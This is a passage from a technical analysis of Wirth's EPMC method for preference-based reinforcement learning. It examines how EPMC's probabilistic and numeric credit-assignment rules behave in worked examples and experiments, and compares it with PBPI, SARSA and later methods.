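The assumption is less suitable when many small choices add up. For example, if every better choice saved one step and the judge preferred the shorter run, a run with the better action in six of ten shared states would always win, whereas Wirth's assumption gives it a 60% chance.

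With an odd number of shared states, we can work out what the estimates should be in this case. The winner is the run that made more of the better choices, and the winner's action in a given state is better with these probabilities:

| Overlap states | Wirth's rule | If the majority of choices decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.688 |
| 11 | 0.545 | 0.623 |
| 101 | 0.505 | 0.540 |

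The rule gives the winner's actions too little credit, especially when the two runs share many states. With 101 shared states, the correct excess over 1/2 is about eight times the excess the rule gives. In such a task, EPMC would still tend to favor the right actions, but it would learn too little from pairs of runs with long overlaps.

### The fixed prior

For each verdict, the rule starts again from a probability of 1/2 for every state. Even after a thousand wins for the direct action in A, it divides the credit for the next win equally among S, A and B, so the entry for A never rises above 0.667.

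It would seem natural to use what the agent has already learned as the prior. In a footnote, Wirth explains that he could not do so because of problems with computing time and numerical stability. However, if the states are independent, the calculation is actually quite short. Let q(s) be the current probability that the winner's action in state *s* is better. In the random-draw model, the chance that *s* settled the verdict is q(s) divided by the sum of these probabilities over all the shared states. Calling this chance c(s), the new probability is

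c(s) + [1 − c(s)] × q(s)

Suppose earlier verdicts have brought the probability of the direct action in A to 0.667 and left the probabilities in S and B at 0.5. If the direct action wins again, its probability rises to 0.8, and further wins bring it close to 1. So the computational obstacle seems smaller than the footnote suggests.

But learned priors would create a new problem, because the rule doesn't allow for two actions being equally good. Over 100 pairs of runs, one of the two actions in S will be at least ten wins ahead of the other more than a third of the time by luck alone. Once the learner is sure about A, each extra win multiplies that action's odds by 5/3 (holding B at 0.5), so a lead of ten wins would give odds of about 165 to 1 for an action that is no better than the other. The crude fixed prior is too cautious about A, but it is much safer in S and B because the luck averages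 out.

Recent work on language model agents gives another reason to doubt that one prior can suit every task. In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do household chores in a text-based simulation and to shop in a simulated online store. They tested whether each step of a successful run was necessary by replaying the run without it, and they rewarded agents for avoiding needless steps. Successful runs averaged 7.9 steps for chores and 5.2 for shopping, compared with 11.3 and 12.6 under a standard training method that gives every step of a run the same credit. Roughly 30% of the standard agent's steps were therefore avoidable in chores and 59% in shopping.

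The share of worse choices in overlap states probably varies between tasks, much as the share of needless steps does, and it should also change as the agent improves. The comparison is imperfect because a needless step is not quite the same as a worse choice in an overlap state.

### Are the states independent?

Wen and colleagues also give an example of steps that depend on one another. An agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out clothes. The trip to the bathroom and the return are both unnecessary. But if we remove only the return, the agent is still in the bathroom and the task fails. The return is a good move only if the agent has already left the cabinet.

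Wen and colleagues handle this by removing a step together with any later steps that its removal makes impossible. This works because their simulated environments let them replay a run with steps missing. EPMC can't test steps this way because it has only the runs and the verdict.

Dependence can change the estimates substantially. Suppose two runs share ten states, and taking the better action in one state raises the chance of having taken the better action in any other from 50% to 60%. Each state has a 10% chance of having settled the verdict, and if it didn't, the winner's action there has a 60% chance of being better. The correct estimate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, while Wirth's rule gives 0.55, so a fairly weak dependence nearly triples the excess over 1/2.

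Wirth's definitions introduce one source of dependence by counting a state several times toward *k* when both runs visit it several times. If an agent pushes a sticking door on two visits and pushing is right on one, it is presumably right on the other. Treating the two visits as independent needlessly dilutes the credit.

### Causes outside the overlap

The rule can credit only choices made in states both runs visited, so it assigns credit wrongly when anything else affects which run is preferred. Following the best policy found so far in the other states removes only some of these other influences.

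Chance is harder to control. In a random environment, a run can lose because the agent happened to slip on a slippery floor, and the rule will still count the loss against the actions in the overlap. More recent methods can have the same problem. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) criticizes techniques that train a model to distribute credit over a run, on the grounds that they confuse the agent's influence on the reward with randomness in the environment.

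Judges also make mistakes. If the judge picks the wrong run 20% of the time, the direct action in A averages 0.8 × 0.667 + 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.6. This is still above 0.5, but the margin shrinks from 0.167 to 0.1. Random events have the same effect if they reverse the result equally often in both directions.

More worryingly, the rule gives its most extreme estimates where outside causes are most likely. If two runs of 100 steps share only their start state, *k* is 1, and a single verdict gives a probability of 1 that the winner's first action was better. But 99 steps of each run lie outside the overlap, and any of them could have decided the result. Two runs that share nearly all their states leave much less room for outside causes, yet they produce estimates close to 0.5. Because updates are gradual, one mistaken verdict moves an entry only part of the way to the estimate. Still, with the same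 learning rate, a verdict on runs that share one state moves an entry at 0.5 ten times as far as a verdict on runs that share ten.

### Credit regardless of position

An equal split also ignores when in a run a choice was made. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* gives the example of a good grade, which is due to studying hard, not to turning over the returned test to look at it. Methods that discount rewards over time tend to give the later action too much credit. Wirth's rule would give the two actions equal credit if both runs visited the relevant states and made different choices there. This improves on discounting, but turning over the test still gets undeserved credit.

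*Temporal GRPO* (2026) measured a related problem in robots that carry out tasks in several stages. The researchers selected groups of runs that had all completed the same early stages before some failed and others succeeded at a later one. When training applied a single signal to each whole run, the robots became worse at the early stages, because later failures counted against early actions that had worked. Assigning credit by stage kept the changes in those early stages close to zero.

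EPMC avoids part of this problem because it derives no preference in states where both runs took the same action. When they took different but equally good actions, the errors average out over many pairs, as they did in S.

But the rule does nothing to reduce these errors in the first place, even where a state's position offers a clue. State B is one step from the goal, so the agent's action there can affect little of the run, while its action at S, the starting state, can affect all of it. The rule gives the winner's action 0.667 in both states.

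## Numeric credit when each step is assumed to contribute equally

The second rule of Wirth and Fürnkranz does take a state's position into account. It uses how much of each run remained when the agent reached a shared state to estimate how much better the rest of the winning run was than the rest of the losing one. Unlike the probabilistic rule, it requires an assumption about how rewards are spread over a run.

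### A preference as an unknown ratio

Wirth supposes that the judge's verdicts follow some hidden return R, and he writes the return of the preferred run *i* as a multiple of the return of the other run *j*:

R(i) = x · R(j)

The learner is not given either return, only whether the factor *x* is above or below 1. The better run has *x* above 1 if all rewards are positive, as when a robot gets a reward of 1 for every second it stays upright, and below 1 if all rewards are negative. In the example with states S, A and B, every step has a reward of −1, so run 1 has a return of −3, run 2 has a return of −6, and *x* is 0.5.

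A ratio suits preferences because it does not depend on the unit of reward, so doubling every reward leaves *x* unchanged. But the ratio does depend on where zero lies. Returns of 10 and 20 have a ratio of 2, while returns of 110 and 120, which differ by the same amount, have a ratio of about 1.09. The designer must therefore know at least whether the task involves collecting positive rewards or avoiding negative ones.

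If the two runs start in the same state with different actions *a* and *a′*, each return is a sample of the Q-value of its first action, so Q(s, a) = x · Q(s, a′). The table stores the relative difference between the two:

Q_rel(s, a, a′) = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)] / Q(s, a′) = x − 1

With positive rewards, an entry of 0.5 means *a* earns 50% more than *a′*. With costs, the better action has the lower entry. For example, an *x* of 0.5 gives −0.5, which means *a* costs 50% less.

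These entries are not probabilities, so Wirth cannot combine them by pairwise coupling. Instead, he scores each action by the average of its entries against all the others. If the entries are exact, the scores always order the actions by Q-value, but the direction depends on the sign of the rewards. For *n* actions, the entries of *a* add up to Q(s, a) · H − n, where H is the sum of 1/Q(s, b) over all actions *b*, which is the same for every *a*. H is positive when rewards are positive, so a higher Q-value gives a higher score. Costs make H negative and reverse the order, so the agent has to pick the lowest score. The averaging formula in the thesis omits this reversal, so anyone implementing the rule for costs needs to add it.

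### The share of a run still to come

So far, the factor *x* tells the learner only about the first action. For a later shared state, the learner needs a second factor *y* that covers only the rest of each run:

R(rest of i) = y · R(rest of j)

To get from *x* to *y*, Wirth assumes that rewards vary little within a run, so every step earns roughly the run's mean reward. He calls this the low-variance assumption. The mean may differ between runs.

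Let run *i* have Lᵢ steps in total, with mᵢ of them remaining at the shared state, and let r̄ᵢ be its mean reward per step. The derivation has four steps:

1. The discounted return of a run is its mean reward times 1 + γ + γ² + …, with one term per step. This gives R(i) ≈ r̄ᵢ (1 − γ^Lᵢ) / (1 − γ).
2. The rest of the run, with discounting restarted at the shared state, has a return of about r̄ᵢ (1 − γ^mᵢ) / (1 − γ).
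3. Putting the first result into R(i) = x · R(j) gives the ratio of the two mean rewards: r̄ᵢ / r̄ⱼ ≈ x (1 − γ^Lⱼ) / (1 − γ^Lᵢ).
4. Multiplying this by the ratio of the remaining sums gives

y ≈ x · [(1 − γ^mᵢ)(1 − γ^Lⱼ)] / [(1 − γ^mⱼ)(1 − γ^Lᵢ)]

The unknown mean rewards have dropped out, so apart from *x* the learner needs only numbers that it can count. Without discounting, each bracket becomes a number of steps:

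y ≈ x · (mᵢ / Lᵢ) / (mⱼ / Lⱼ)

The learner multiplies *x* by the share of run *i* that remained and divides by the share of run *j* that remained. Suppose a robot stays upright for 100 seconds in run *i* and 40 in run *j*, and wobbles in the same way after 20 seconds in both. Then *x* is 2.5, the remaining shares are 80% and 50%, and *y* is 2.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 4. This is exactly the ratio of the times the robot stayed up after the wobble, which were 80 seconds and 20 seconds.

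The formula printed in the thesis has an extra 1 in every exponent because the sum behind it includes one term too many. The extra term would be correct if the final state also earned a reward. The difference is small for long trajectories.

Discounting has a larger effect. Suppose runs of 200 and 300 steps share a state 50 steps in. Without discounting, the lengths alone give a factor of 0.9. With γ = 0.98, the discount Wirth uses to compare runs in his experiments, the factor is 0.97, so the credit falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. Rewards more than 150 steps away barely count, so the remaining 150 steps of one run count nearly the same as the remaining 250 of the other. A strong discount therefore concentrates the credit near the ends of runs.

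### When the verdict gives no margin

The formula still requires *x*, which can't be determined from an ordinary verdict. With graded feedback, the judge supplies it. This is demanding because the judge has to state that one run was worth, for example, 2.5 times as much as the other, not just that it was "much better". In Wirth's tests with graded feedback, a program, not a person, calculated *x* from the hidden returns.

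For binary feedback, Wirth sets *x* to 1, which he describes as "at least slightly better", although a value of 1 literally means the runs are equally good. Setting *x* to 1 is a cautious bound because the true *x* is above 1 for positive rewards and below 1 for costs, so the estimate understates the difference between the runs.

Each verdict also produces an estimate for the reverse entry, which compares the loser's action with the winner's. In the robot example, setting *x* to 1 gives *y* = 1.6. The winner's action gets 0.6, and the loser's gets 1/1.6 − 1 = −0.375. The true values are 3 and −0.75, so the first estimate is too low and the second too high. Wirth averages the two kinds of estimate so that their errors partly offset each other. But an entry receives both kinds only if its action wins some comparisons and loses others. If an action wins every time, all its estimates are too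 low, so their average is too low as well.

Sometimes *y* falls on the wrong side of 1, which would mean that the losing run did better from the shared state onward. Wirth omits these values, reasoning that they contradict the verdict and are probably estimation errors.

### The example under the numeric rule

In the example, the judge preferred run 1, which has three steps, to run 2, which has six. Since rewards are negative, the learner keeps values of *y* below 1 and drops those above 1.

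| State | Share of run 1 still to come | Share of run 2 still to come | True *y* | Estimate with *x* = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3/3 | 6/6 | 0.5 | 1 | entry of 0 |
| A | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | kept, entry of −0.2 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 | 2 | dropped |

(With the extra 1 in the exponents, the estimates are 0.875 in A and 1.75 in B, and the outcome is the same.)

From a single verdict, the learner correctly attributed the slower run entirely to the choice in A. The probabilistic rule gave the same credit in S, A and B and needed many more verdicts to tell them apart.

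The odd value for B comes from setting *x* to 1, which assumes that both runs have the same total cost. Each of run 1's three steps must then cost twice as much as each of run 2's six. Both runs have one step left in B, so run 1's last step appears to cost twice as much as run 2's. Graded feedback would give the learner the correct *x*, 0.5, and therefore the true *y* in every row, including the tie in B.

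If every step contributes equally, the estimate equals the true *y* divided by the true *x*. The learner therefore keeps a preference only if the winner's advantage, measured as a ratio, was greater in the rest of the run than in the whole run. This means that every preference it keeps is correct for the two runs at hand, but it also discards some correct ones. Suppose the robot that stayed up for 100 seconds reached the wobble after 60, and the one that stayed up for 40 reached it after 10. The first then had 40 seconds left and the second had 30, so the winner stayed up longer after its action. The estimate is 0.4/0.75 = 0.53, so the learner drops this preference even though it is correct.

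Even a preference in the right direction can depend on luck in later steps. If we add a state between S and A where the choice makes no difference, the runs take four and seven steps. The irrelevant choice gets an entry of −0.125, and the choice in A gets −0.3. It would take more verdicts to average out the −0.125, but the rule already gives it less than half the weight of the other entry.

### No credit for the first choice

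The entry in S is zero because the whole run is still to come at the start, so both shares are 100% and *y* equals *x*. When *x* is set to 1, the entry is 1 − 1 = 0. The reverse entry is also zero, so averaging leaves the result at zero. Discounting does not change it either. The formula therefore implies that a binary verdict provides no information about the choice made at the start of both runs, though the thesis does not mention this.

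In the example this is harmless, because the choice in S makes no difference. But if the detour comes right after S, so that run 2 goes S → D → E → F → A → B → goal, the choice in S is the only one that matters, and it still gets zero. In A and B, both runs have the same number of steps left, the estimate is 2, and the learner discards this estimate. The learner could process any number of such runs without detecting that one of the actions in S adds three steps.

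PBPI has the opposite limitation, since it learns only about first actions. The numeric rule can overcome its limitation if the agent passes through the state later in a run, either by returning to it or by starting other runs elsewhere. Wirth's test tasks may have hidden the problem. In one, he draws start states at random from the whole state space. In the others, he divides each continuous dimension into ten intervals, so the agent can stay in its starting cell for several steps or return to it.

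Graded feedback solves the problem, because S then gets *x* − 1 = −0.5. A bound slightly different from 1, such as 0.9 for costs, would also solve it, but would overstate the difference whenever the preferred run was better by less than 10%.

### Lengths set the size and the verdict sets the sign

Setting *x* to 1 also leaves only the lengths of the runs, the position of the shared state and the discount on the right-hand side of the formula, a consequence Wirth does not discuss. The verdict determines which run counts as the winner, and thus which values pass the filter, but not their size.

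Suppose the judge had preferred run 2 instead. The two estimates would become their reciprocals, 1.25 in A and 0.5 in B. The learner would drop A and credit run 2's action in B with an entry of −0.5. Even if the judge cared about something other than length, such as how smoothly a robot moves, the amount of credit would still depend on length.

When two runs are equally long and reach a shared state at the same step, the estimate is 1 and the entry is zero. This makes the method almost unusable for some tasks. In the cancer simulation that Fürnkranz and colleagues used to test PBPI, treatment lasts six months, so the runs of any two surviving patients are equally long. If both patients had the same tumor size and toxicity in the same month, the learner would learn nothing about which dose was better, however clear the doctor's preference was.

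### One expensive step

The rule can also fail when the runs differ in length. Suppose the direct step from A to B costs 5, perhaps because it crosses rough ground, and every other step still costs 1. Run 1 now costs 7 and run 2 costs 6, so the judge prefers run 2, and the detour is the right choice in A.

With run 2 as the winner, the estimate for A is (5/6)/(2/3) = 1.25. This is above 1, so the learner drops the only correct preference available. The estimate for B is (1/6)/(1/3) = 0.5, so run 2's action there is credited as twice as good as the other, although both actions in B have the same cost.

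The mistake in B would average out over many pairs of runs, because either action in B is equally likely to appear in the winning run. The failure in A would persist, because every comparison between the direct route and the detour gives 1.25, which the learner drops. The probabilistic rule would do better in A, where the detour wins every comparison and gets 0.667 each time.

Graded feedback does not help either. The true *x* is 6/7, which lowers the estimate for A to 1.07, but it should be below 1. The error comes from the learner's assumption that costs are spread evenly across steps, not from the lack of a margin of victory. Run 1 has a mean cost of 2.33 per step, so the learner assigns the run's last two steps a total cost of 4.67, when they actually cost 6.

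### Tasks that fit the assumption

Wirth argues that the assumption holds for every task that amounts to finding the shortest or longest run. His examples are planning, with a penalty for each step of the plan, and navigation, with the same penalty for each unit of time. Balancing a pole for as long as possible also fits, with a reward for each step. He writes that many real-world tasks fit. In a survey published the same year, Wirth and colleagues write that the assumption reduces the number of preferences needed, but warn that many domains do not satisfy it.

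The learner hardly needs a judge in the tasks that best fit this assumption. If every step carries the same penalty in every run, the learner can count its own steps and has to be told only once that shorter runs are better. It could then set *x* to Lᵢ/Lⱼ, and without discounting the formula would reduce to mᵢ/mⱼ, which is the exact answer.

A judge can add more information when quality is steady within each run but differs between runs, as when one robot walks smoothly throughout and another walks jerkily. This case also satisfies the low-variance assumption, which concerns only variation within a run. But when *x* is set to 1, the binary version discards the difference between the runs' mean rewards, which is what the judge noticed.

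#### Rewards that come only at the end

Wirth also includes tasks, such as games, in which the only reward comes at the end and depends on the result. He says that these also have low variance, which is true in absolute terms, since a single reward of 1 in a game of 100 moves gives a variance of about 0.01. But the formula requires the rest of a run to earn a return in proportion to its length. If the whole reward comes at the end, the rest of a game contains all of it, no matter how few moves remain. Without discounting, the true *y* therefore equals *x* in every shared state.

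Suppose winning a game is worth 2 and losing it is worth 1. (A loss can't be worth 0 or −1, because no positive *x* would then satisfy R(i) = x · R(j).) Two games reach the same position after 20 moves. The first is won after 40 moves and the second lost after 60. The estimate is (20/40)/(40/60) = 0.75, so the learner drops it. If the win had taken 60 moves and the loss 40, the estimate would have been 1.33 and the learner would have kept it. The true *y* is 2 in both cases. When two games share a position at the same move, the learner therefore uses wins that took longer than the loss and ignores quicker ones.

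The claim is easier to defend when late rewards are discounted. A reward of 1 for reaching a goal is then worth more the sooner it comes, so the judge ranks runs as if every step carried a penalty. The thesis describes two of its test tasks both ways. In the appendix, an underpowered car earns a reward of 1 only when it gets out of a valley, while in the chapter on experiments it receives a penalty for every step. In the pole-balancing task, the appendix gives a penalty for letting the pole fall, while the chapter gives a reward for every stable step.

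Both descriptions lead to the same verdicts, but only the versions with a reward or cost per step fit the formula. For the car, this means treating the rewards as negative and keeping values of *y* below 1. Someone who used the positive goal reward as given would keep values above 1, and would drop every correct preference in states that both runs reached at the same step. So rewards at the end fit the assumption when the task is about speed or survival, but not when only the result counts.

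### A grid with random step costs

Wirth tested how much worse the rule performs when step penalties vary. The agent had to cross a 5 × 5 grid from the upper left corner to the lower right, with step penalties drawn from a normal distribution. He compared the resulting policy with the best one found by SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that receives the numeric reward for every step. The losses below are relative to SARSA, and the rows are ordered by how much the penalties varied relative to their mean.

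| Mean penalty | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Loss, binary feedback | Loss, graded feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 2 | 4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 10.2% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 3.33 | 33% | 16.4% | 11.7% |
| 50 | 16.66 | 33% | 17.1% | 11.5% |

Wirth concludes that the policy "degrades gracefully" and that only extreme violations cause a substantial loss. With binary feedback, the loss depends almost entirely on the relative variation, as one would expect from a rule built on ratios. A deviation of 10% causes a 4.3% loss whether the mean penalty is 10 or 50. For relative deviations of 10% or more, the loss was roughly half the deviation.

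Graded feedback reduced the shortfall in return in every setting, but only by 8% to 36%. The learner knew *x* exactly in these tests, so the remaining shortfall cannot come from the missing margin. Spreading costs evenly over each run is the more likely cause, as it was in the example with the high-cost step.

The test is fairly mild, however. Without diagonal moves, every shortest route across the grid takes eight steps, and any detour adds at least two more. With a mean penalty of 50 per step, an agent that chose among the eight-step routes without regard to penalties would incur about 400 on average. The losses in the last row of the table imply that SARSA's policy incurred roughly 315 to 335, so such an agent would lose roughly 65 to 85 points relative to SARSA. The numeric rule lost 54 with binary feedback and 39 with graded feedback. It seems to have learned something about which steps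 had low penalties, but much of its success probably came from finding a short route.

The random penalties were also spread symmetrically around a single mean, with no rare, very large ones. Even in the most extreme settings, the standard deviation was a third of the mean, which keeps about 99.9% of the penalties negative, as the rule requires. The step that misled the learner in the example had a penalty five times as large as the others. Even in the grid's most extreme settings, such a penalty would lie twelve standard deviations from the mean, so the test provides little evidence about tasks with an occasional heavily penalized mistake.

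## How many comparisons the two rules needed in experiments

Wirth compared the two rules on three simulated control tasks, which suit the numeric rule because every step carries the same reward or penalty. In cart pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in mountain car, it rocks an underpowered car out of a valley. Both tasks also appeared in the tests of PBPI. In the third task, acrobot, two linked rods hang from a fixed point, and the agent has to swing the free end above a certain height using only a motor at the joint between the rods.

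In each task the agent can push one way, push the other way or do nothing, and random noise slightly alters the effect of the action. Wirth divided each dimension of the state into ten intervals, so cart pole and mountain car, which have two dimensions, have 100 cells each, and the acrobot, which has four, has 10,000.

A program, not a person, compared the runs. It calculated each run's return with a discount of γ = 0.98 and chose the run with the higher return. Since every step within a task gives the same reward, the program in effect chose the longer run in cart pole and the shorter run in the other two tasks.

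Wirth repeated each experiment 100 times and reported the median return and quartiles. He measured the agent's performance when it always took the action it currently estimated to be best, so exploratory actions did not lower the scores.

### Small batches against large ones

Wirth mainly varied the number of runs per iteration, *n*, using 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Since the judge compared every pair of runs, an iteration produced 1, 6, 15, 28 or 45 verdicts. The total number of verdicts was the same for every *n*, so fewer runs per iteration meant more policy updates. For example, 450 verdicts allow 450 updates with two runs per iteration, but only 10 with ten runs.

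The table shows how many verdicts per iteration each rule needed before it settled reliably on a good policy.

| Task | Cells | Numeric rule | Probabilistic rule | Which rule did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 100 | 1 | 15 | Numeric, by a wide margin |
| Mountain car | 100 | 1 | 1 | About equal |
| Acrobot | 10,000 | 1 | 45 | Numeric, by a wide margin |

The numeric rule never needed more than one verdict per iteration. In cart pole, it learned faster with small batches than with large ones for the same total number of verdicts.

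The probabilistic rule was less reliable. With one comparison per iteration in cart pole, its median trial had not converged after 600 comparisons. Batches of 15 fixed this, and larger batches did not help further. In the acrobot task, the rule needed batches of 45, the largest Wirth tried.

Wirth attributes the numeric rule's advantage to its built-in assumption that rewards are uniform. This agrees with the example of states S, A and B, where the numeric rule needed far fewer verdicts. But the assumption doesn't fully explain why the probabilistic rule needed large *batches*. Wirth tuned the learning rate, and a low learning rate also averages over many verdicts, even if they arrive one at a time.

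The unrestricted exploration in the first run of each iteration may be part of the reason, because it conflicts with the probabilistic rule's assumptions. It affects every verdict when there are two runs per iteration, 5 of the 15 verdicts when there are six, and 9 of the 45 when there are ten.

In mountain car, the probabilistic rule converged slightly faster, while the numeric rule ended with a slightly better policy. The random start states may have helped the probabilistic rule because they let it learn about any state from the first action of a run. The numeric rule gives that action no credit when the verdict is binary.

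Wirth concludes that updating the policy soon and collecting new verdicts on the improved version is usually better than collecting more verdicts on the old one. This is good advice if the main constraint is the number of verdicts, but small batches also require many more runs. Collecting 450 verdicts takes 900 runs at two runs per iteration, but only 100 at ten runs per iteration.

The difference matters if a person has to watch the runs. An acrobot run can last 500 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 25 seconds. Watching 900 runs of that length would take more than six hours, and watching 100 would take about 42 minutes. A judge who could remember ten runs well enough to rank them might prefer the large batches, even if the agent needed more comparisons in total.

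### PBPI: a calculation instead of a test

Wirth reports that in cart pole and mountain car, the comparisons EPMC needs to converge would be enough for only one iteration of PBPI. PBPI uses 300 or more comparisons per iteration, so EPMC must have needed between 300 and 600 in these tasks.

He does not claim this for the acrobot, where his learning curves extend to 2,000 comparisons. That would be enough for six iterations of PBPI.

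Because the difference seemed so large, Wirth did not plot PBPI's results next to EPMC's, so we don't know how good PBPI's policy would be after its one iteration. The figure of 300 comes from settings that Fürnkranz and colleagues chose for other purposes, not from a search for the fewest comparisons PBPI needs. EPMC probably needs fewer, but the experiments don't show how many fewer.

Wirth's experiments also don't show how much of the reduction in comparisons comes from crediting later states, although Wirth cites the improvement over PBPI as evidence that credit assignment matters. EPMC also keeps its old estimates, favors promising actions and updates its policy more often, and any of these could reduce the number of comparisons needed. The experiments don't include a version of EPMC that credits only the first action of each run, which would have separated the effect of crediting later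 states from the others.

### SARSA and the value of seeing every reward

Wirth also compared EPMC with SARSA, the reward-based algorithm from his grid test. After each step, SARSA moves its estimate for the action it just took toward the reward it received plus its current estimate for the next action.

This comparison counted runs instead of verdicts. EPMC made ten runs per iteration, the setting that gives the most verdicts per run, so 500 runs produce 2,250 verdicts.

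SARSA did much better than EPMC in cart pole. Its lead was smaller in the acrobot task and slight in mountain car. In mountain car, Wirth tried 625 combinations of settings for SARSA without beating the preference-based methods, and had to try another 625 to find one that did. He sees this as a sign that SARSA can be harder to tune.

The abstract of *EPMC*, which covers the same three tasks, is more favorable to the preference method. It compares the numeric rule with SARSA(λ), a form of SARSA that also passes each correction back to earlier steps, and reports that EPMC "converges somewhat slower" but that its policies are "almost as good or better".

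The thesis also reports that EPMC is slower, but SARSA did better in all three of its tasks. The extra tuning may explain the disagreement about mountain car, since SARSA did not beat EPMC there until Wirth extended the search. It does not explain SARSA's large lead in cart pole. Part of that lead may reflect speed, because a slowly converging method will look worse after the same number of runs even if it eventually finds an equally good policy. Still, the thesis does not support the claim that EPMC's policies are sometimes better.

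#### Graded verdicts helped only slightly

EPMC has two obvious disadvantages against SARSA. Its preferences don't include how much better one run was than the other, and it gets no feedback about states that only one of the runs visited. To measure the effect of the first, Wirth gave the numeric rule the exact ratio *x* between the two returns. This improved the results only slightly in all three tasks, so the missing margins can account for only a small part of SARSA's lead. He infers that the second disadvantage is probably more important.

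That is plausible, but SARSA has another advantage that the experiment did not isolate. It can use what it has already learned about the next state, whereas EPMC has to wait for the verdict on the whole run. The pattern across tasks doesn't clearly support Wirth's explanation either. Two runs are less likely to share states when there are 10,000 cells than when there are 100, so we might expect EPMC to fall furthest behind in the acrobot task. Instead it fell furthest behind in cart pole. (This is not decisive, because a large table also slows SARSA down.)

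The small benefit from graded verdicts may also be specific to these tasks. Here the lengths of two runs determine the margin between them, and the numeric rule already uses those lengths. If a judge cared about something other than length, a graded verdict could add much more.

The batch size matters too. The 45 verdicts on ten runs give the learner a complete ranking, and a run near the top probably beat one near the bottom by more than it beat the run just below it. An agent that made only two runs per iteration would not have this information, so it might benefit more from grades.

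### The verdicts spent on tuning

Wirth's counts leave out the verdicts he used to choose EPMC's settings. He tried 1,000 combinations of settings, with ten values each for the learning rate and the exploration parameter. This was practical because a program supplied the verdicts and EPMC takes only a fraction of a second to assign credit and update its policy.

With a human judge, the search for settings would take far more verdicts than the learning itself. If a single trial takes 300 verdicts, trying each combination once would take 300,000. Anyone using EPMC with real people would have to tune it in a simulator or accept untuned settings, which could give worse results than those in the thesis.

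### Tests by other researchers

Wirth's simulated judge also never made mistakes. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the probabilistic version of EPMC with judges that did. In most of their experiments, the probability that the judge preferred the better run was

1 / (1 + e^(−d/c))

where *d* is the difference between the two returns and *c* sets the amount of noise. For example, if *c* is 100 and one run of the mountain car reaches the goal 100 steps sooner than another, the judge prefers it 73% of the time. With *c* at 0.001, the lowest value they used, the judge is almost always right unless the returns are equal.

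They used three tasks and ran each method 100 times:

- RiverSwim has six states and two actions. The agent can easily find a small reward, but has to keep exploring to find a larger one.
- The second task consists of randomly generated problems with ten states and five actions.
- The third is Wirth's version of mountain car.

The paper's own method, Dueling Posterior Sampling, estimates a reward for each action in each state. It did significantly better than EPMC in tests that included judges with almost no noise, so the judges' errors cannot fully explain the difference.

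The way Novoseller and colleagues measured success may have contributed to EPMC's poor results. They counted the reward an agent collects while it is still learning, which EPMC reduces by always taking some random actions. They point out that Wirth's plots do not show this effect, since he evaluated the learned policy with exploration switched off. EPMC could therefore find a reasonable policy and still do badly by their standard.

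This explanation does not apply to a later test by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), which judged each method by the best policy it had found after using all its runs. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* compared EPMC with Dueling Posterior Sampling and the paper's own new method, PEPS, which steers the agent toward each state in turn and compares actions there.

One task was a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent starts in the upper left corner and moves only right or down until it reaches the lower right corner. Three randomly placed squares each give a reward of 1/3. The other task consisted of random problems with 20 states, in which every run lasts five steps. Each experiment was repeated 32 times.

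PEPS did best in both tasks. Xu and colleagues write that EPMC "learns very slowly" and that it hardly improved when they allowed it more runs. They suggest that it explores almost at random because it cannot explore efficiently until it has good estimates of the Q-values.

Their budgets were also small. In the grid, they allowed two to eight runs for each of the 15 squares from which the agent can still move, or 30 to 120 in total. If EPMC made two runs per iteration, 120 runs would give it only 60 comparisons. At the higher of their two noise levels, the judge preferred a run with the maximum reward of 2/3 to a run with no reward only 66% of the time.

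A more basic problem may be that Xu and colleagues used the numeric rule, since the paper they cite for EPMC introduced it. If they used it with binary verdicts, learning would have been impossible on their tasks. Every route through the grid takes six steps, and the agent reaches a given square at the same step whichever way it goes. In the random problems, too, each state can occur at only one of the five steps. As in the cancer simulation, the numeric rule would then record no difference between any two actions, and a larger budget could not have helped.

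## Exploration and the mix of actions that get compared

When feedback comes as preferences, an agent has to explore to learn both what its actions do and what the judge likes. Suppose a robot is learning to cross a furnished room. By moving around, it can discover that a gap behind the sofa leads to the door. But it cannot discover whether the judge minds scratched furniture until it has scratched some and the judge has compared that run with another. With numeric rewards, the robot would learn about both at every step, but Wirth and colleagues point out that an agent learning from preferences gets feedback only on comparisons it explicitly requests.

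Some methods explore the environment and the judge's preferences separately. Wirth describes one by Akrour and colleagues that gives a bonus to policies that visit different states from earlier ones, so that the judge sees something new. EPMC instead varies its actions at random and has the judge compare every pair of runs in the batch, on the assumption that varied runs will also reveal enough about the judge's preferences. Wirth chose this undirected exploration because it copes better with large problems, although he notes that directed methods usually do better in small ones.

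### Why equal comparisons matter

PBPI explores by comparing every pair of actions equally often in each sampled state. This uses many comparisons on bad actions, but the results are easy to interpret. If all opponents are equally common, an action's win rate estimates its chance of beating an opponent chosen uniformly at random, as *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) notes.

Without equal comparisons, counting wins per action can give the wrong answer. Suppose a state has three actions. Good beats mid 60% of the time, and both beat bad 90% of the time. Now suppose that 90% of good's comparisons are with mid, while 90% of mid's comparisons are with bad:

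- Good wins 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 63%.
- Mid wins 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%.

| Action | Win rate with equal comparisons | Win rate with the uneven mix |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 75% | 63% |
| Mid | 65% | 85% |
| Bad | 10% | 10% |

Mid looks much better than good only because it had easier opponents.

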